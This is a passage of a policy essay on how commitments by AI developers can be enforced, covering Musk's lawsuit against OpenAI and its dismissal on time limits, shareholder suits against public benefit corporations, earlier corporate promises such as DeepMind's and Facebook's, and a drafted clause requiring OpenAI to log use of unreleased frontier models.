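If an attorney general decides not to act, someone else can enforce the condition only if they have standing, the right to bring the claim. Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor has standing. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and later claimed that its leaders had used a charity to build a business.

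By the time of the trial, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). He alleged that OpenAI had accepted gifts for a specific charitable purpose and used them for something else, and that OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly profited from those gifts. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

Elon Musk wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their positions, undo the restructuring and return money to OpenAI's nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) put the sum at more than $130 billion, while *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (CBS News) put it at $150 billion.

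OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed about standing in her January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw. She relied on a 1964 case in which California's Supreme Court let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity sue alongside the attorney general. That court reasoned partly that leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. Later authorities extended this right to donors. OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money by donating through intermediaries, but the judge let the case go to trial.

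In March 2025 the judge called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up" and refused to halt the restructuring, Law360 reported. She said that if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" toward Musk. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, read this as a signal that the challenge could succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had that standing, so the ruling probably strengthened their position in the negotiations that spring.

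Vague promises cause trouble, as Musk's funding of OpenAI shows. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed, because it would be a lie if they changed course three months later. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, although Altman's enthusiasm was not the commitment he had asked for. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune that a donor can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert without a binding contract.

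### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The time limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had filed the federal case in August 2024, so he couldn't base the charitable trust claim on harm from before August 2021. He testified that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct by 2021.

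The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They therefore didn't reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a competitor, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge didn't rule on remedies either. Schrager, of the legal newspaper Daily Journal, reported that an expert witness had spent an hour tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict. So OpenAI can't fairly cite the case as proof that its restructuring was lawful, and no court has yet ruled on how much it would have to return.

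Musk complained that the judge had handed out "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet", according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). He exaggerated, because time limits for suing generally start when the person suing knew or should have known about the harm, and OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit arm in 2019. But he had a point about the details, since the judge noted in a January ruling that nothing in the evidence suggested Altman had told Musk that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit.

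A condition can avoid this dispute by requiring the developer to report certain events to the enforcer and starting the time limit for suing only when the report arrives. California's attorney general is less likely to run out of time, since he has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He wasn't a party to Musk's case, so the verdict doesn't bind him.

Musk said immediately that he would appeal. A party usually has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing, and his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By about mid-August she hadn't done so and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal, according to a Chinese-language case update on Mondaq. No appeal in this case is known to have followed by December.

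In July the judge had appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. If the parties settle, a court may never decide the main question. The appeal by Musk's company xAI that some news reports mentioned that summer was in a separate trade-secret case, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows.

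A California case from 2005 offers donors a better model for an enforceable promise. A foundation had endowed a professorship at UCLA on condition that the money would pass to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the terms. The court let the donor sue when UCLA allegedly failed to appoint someone qualified. The condition also gave that school a reason to watch UCLA. The OpenAI Foundation's control shares could carry a similar condition, passing to a named independent charity if the Foundation's directors tried to give them up.

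### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not customers or members of the public, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated benefit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

A listing therefore greatly lowers the threshold. At OpenAI's private valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $25 billion, and only a handful of investors own that much. If OpenAI listed, $2 million in stock would be enough. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, a group of shareholders could reach the threshold with about 24,100 shares, which a charity or a few wealthy individuals could afford.

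The right to sue over the mission is limited. Directors satisfy their duty to balance profit against the public benefit if they have no conflict of interest and make an informed decision that a reasonable person could approve. Shareholders would have a good case if directors ignored the public benefit, but not if they gave it less weight than critics wanted. Even when shareholders win, directors usually don't have to pay damages. It is also uncertain whether the threshold applies to OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions, because that rule replaces the balancing duty.

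OpenAI's nonprofit gives outsiders another way to enforce conditions. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for failing to remove company directors who undermine the mission. A dissenting Foundation director might also be able to sue, because the 1964 California decision let a charity's trustees do so. If so, Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter could credibly threaten to sue when the rest of the board outvotes them. Anthropic has no controlling charity, so apart from its trust's power to replace directors, enforcement would fall mostly to shareholders.

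Negotiators can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving a named outsider the right to enforce a condition, which contract law generally allows. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that even donors with written gift agreements sometimes can't go to court, and the group has drafted model legislation to change that.

### How four earlier promises turned out

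When Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained promises that Google wouldn't use their technology for military purposes and would set up an ethics board. Google never disclosed who sat on the board or what it decided. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory, and in 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the 2014 promises because they have never seen the full terms, and the people best placed to complain were by then Google's employees.

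Ben & Jerry's had a much better agreement. Its 2000 sale contract with Unilever made the independent board responsible for the social mission and Unilever responsible for finances and operations. In 2021 the board supported ending sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would continue those sales.

Ben & Jerry's board sued, but a judge refused to block the transfer because the board hadn't shown irreparable harm. The board and Unilever settled on confidential terms, and in 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement. In December 2025 Magnum, the company that had taken over Unilever's ice cream business, introduced term limits that made the board's chair ineligible to continue. The independent board had a contract and the right to sue, but the contract didn't clearly specify who decided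 when a business decision affected the mission. OpenAI's agreements have a similar gap because they don't define what counts as a safety matter.

The conversion of Blue Cross of California, which OpenAI's critics had cited as a model, produced the most reliable result. The health insurer initially gave the public nothing, and endowed two foundations only after pressure from state officials and consumer groups. Once the foundations owned the assets, nobody had to check every year whether the insurer was keeping its word. Transferring assets works well for securing money, but it gave the foundations no lasting say over how the insurer did business, and a condition on AI would usually need to provide that.

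Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC under an order that took effect in 2012, was to last 20 years and required an outside assessment every two years. In 2018, journalists and a whistleblower, rather than the assessor, revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015, but the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

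In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a record $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its revenue the year before. Its share price rose when news of the settlement broke. The FTC also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. The case shows that an outside assessor is of little use without the right to test a company's claims independently, and that even a penalty this large may come too late to change a company's behavior.

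### Rewriting a vague commitment

Clause 18 of California's MOU requires OpenAI to give the attorney general "timely information about its operations". It sets no deadline and doesn't specify what information he should receive. An amended version could deal with the risk of a few leaders having exclusive use of the strongest models:

> 1. This clause applies from the day anyone at OpenAI uses a covered model for anything except safety testing. A covered model is an unreleased model that took more computing power to train than any model OpenAI has released, or that outperforms all of them on tests chosen by the assessor.
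> 2. OpenAI Group shall give the assessor a complete log of who used the model, for what purpose, with how much computing power and with which safeguards switched off. The assessor may inspect the original records.
> 3. The first log is due within 14 days, and further logs every 30 days until OpenAI releases or deletes the model.
> 4. The attorneys general of California and Delaware shall jointly appoint the assessor, and OpenAI Group shall pay the assessor's costs. The assessor or California's attorney general may enforce this clause in the San Francisco Superior Court.
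> 5. If a log is more than seven days late, or the assessor certifies that it is materially incomplete, OpenAI Group shall suspend all use of the model except safety testing and the defense of its own computer systems. For each day that any other use continues, it shall pay $20 million to a research fund that neither OpenAI nor the state controls.
> 6. The suspension ends when the assessor receives a complete log, or after ten days unless the court extends it. OpenAI may ask the court to end it sooner.
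> 7. OpenAI Group is a party to this clause, which lasts for five years, including after any stock listing or change of control. The time limit for suing over a breach starts when the attorney general learns of it.

Suppose 30 researchers start using a covered model on 1 March. The first log is due by 15 March. If it hasn't arrived on 23 March, OpenAI Group has to suspend the model. If executives keep using it through 31 March, OpenAI Group owes nine daily payments, or $180 million. Nobody has to prove bad intent or harm. Under the present clause, the attorney general might not learn that the model existed, and if he did, he would have to argue in court about what "timely" means.

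The $20 million is an example calculated from the formula at the start. If secret use of the model is worth $5 million a day, and there is a 50% chance that someone notices and a 50% chance that the payment is then upheld, the breach stops being profitable at $20 million. If secret use is worth more than $5 million a day to the model's users, the payment has to be larger.

OpenAI would probably object first to the payment. California courts don't enforce a contractual payment that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the harm to the public from a missing log is hard to estimate. The state could instead use penalties that a statute already allows, or rely on the suspension alone.

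OpenAI would also object, reasonably, that the log would expose its research plans. The assessor could keep the log confidential and tell the attorneys general only whether it was complete and whether anything in it needed investigation. The definition of a covered model would cause more trouble. OpenAI might have to report many harmless experiments, while a small but very capable model could fall outside the definition until the assessor could test it.

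The suspension raises a harder problem, because it lets an assessor interrupt important research at a company worth over a trillion dollars. A mistaken or hostile assessor could do real damage in ten days. OpenAI would also object that its competitors could keep working during that time. To meet these objections, the attorneys general could shorten the suspension, give OpenAI a say in choosing the assessor, and agree to drop the clause if a law imposed the same duty on every frontier AI developer.

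Even this clause could fail if executives falsified the log. The assessor would need to compare the log with the cloud providers' records of how much computing power OpenAI had used, and to interview the people who run the models, without their managers present.
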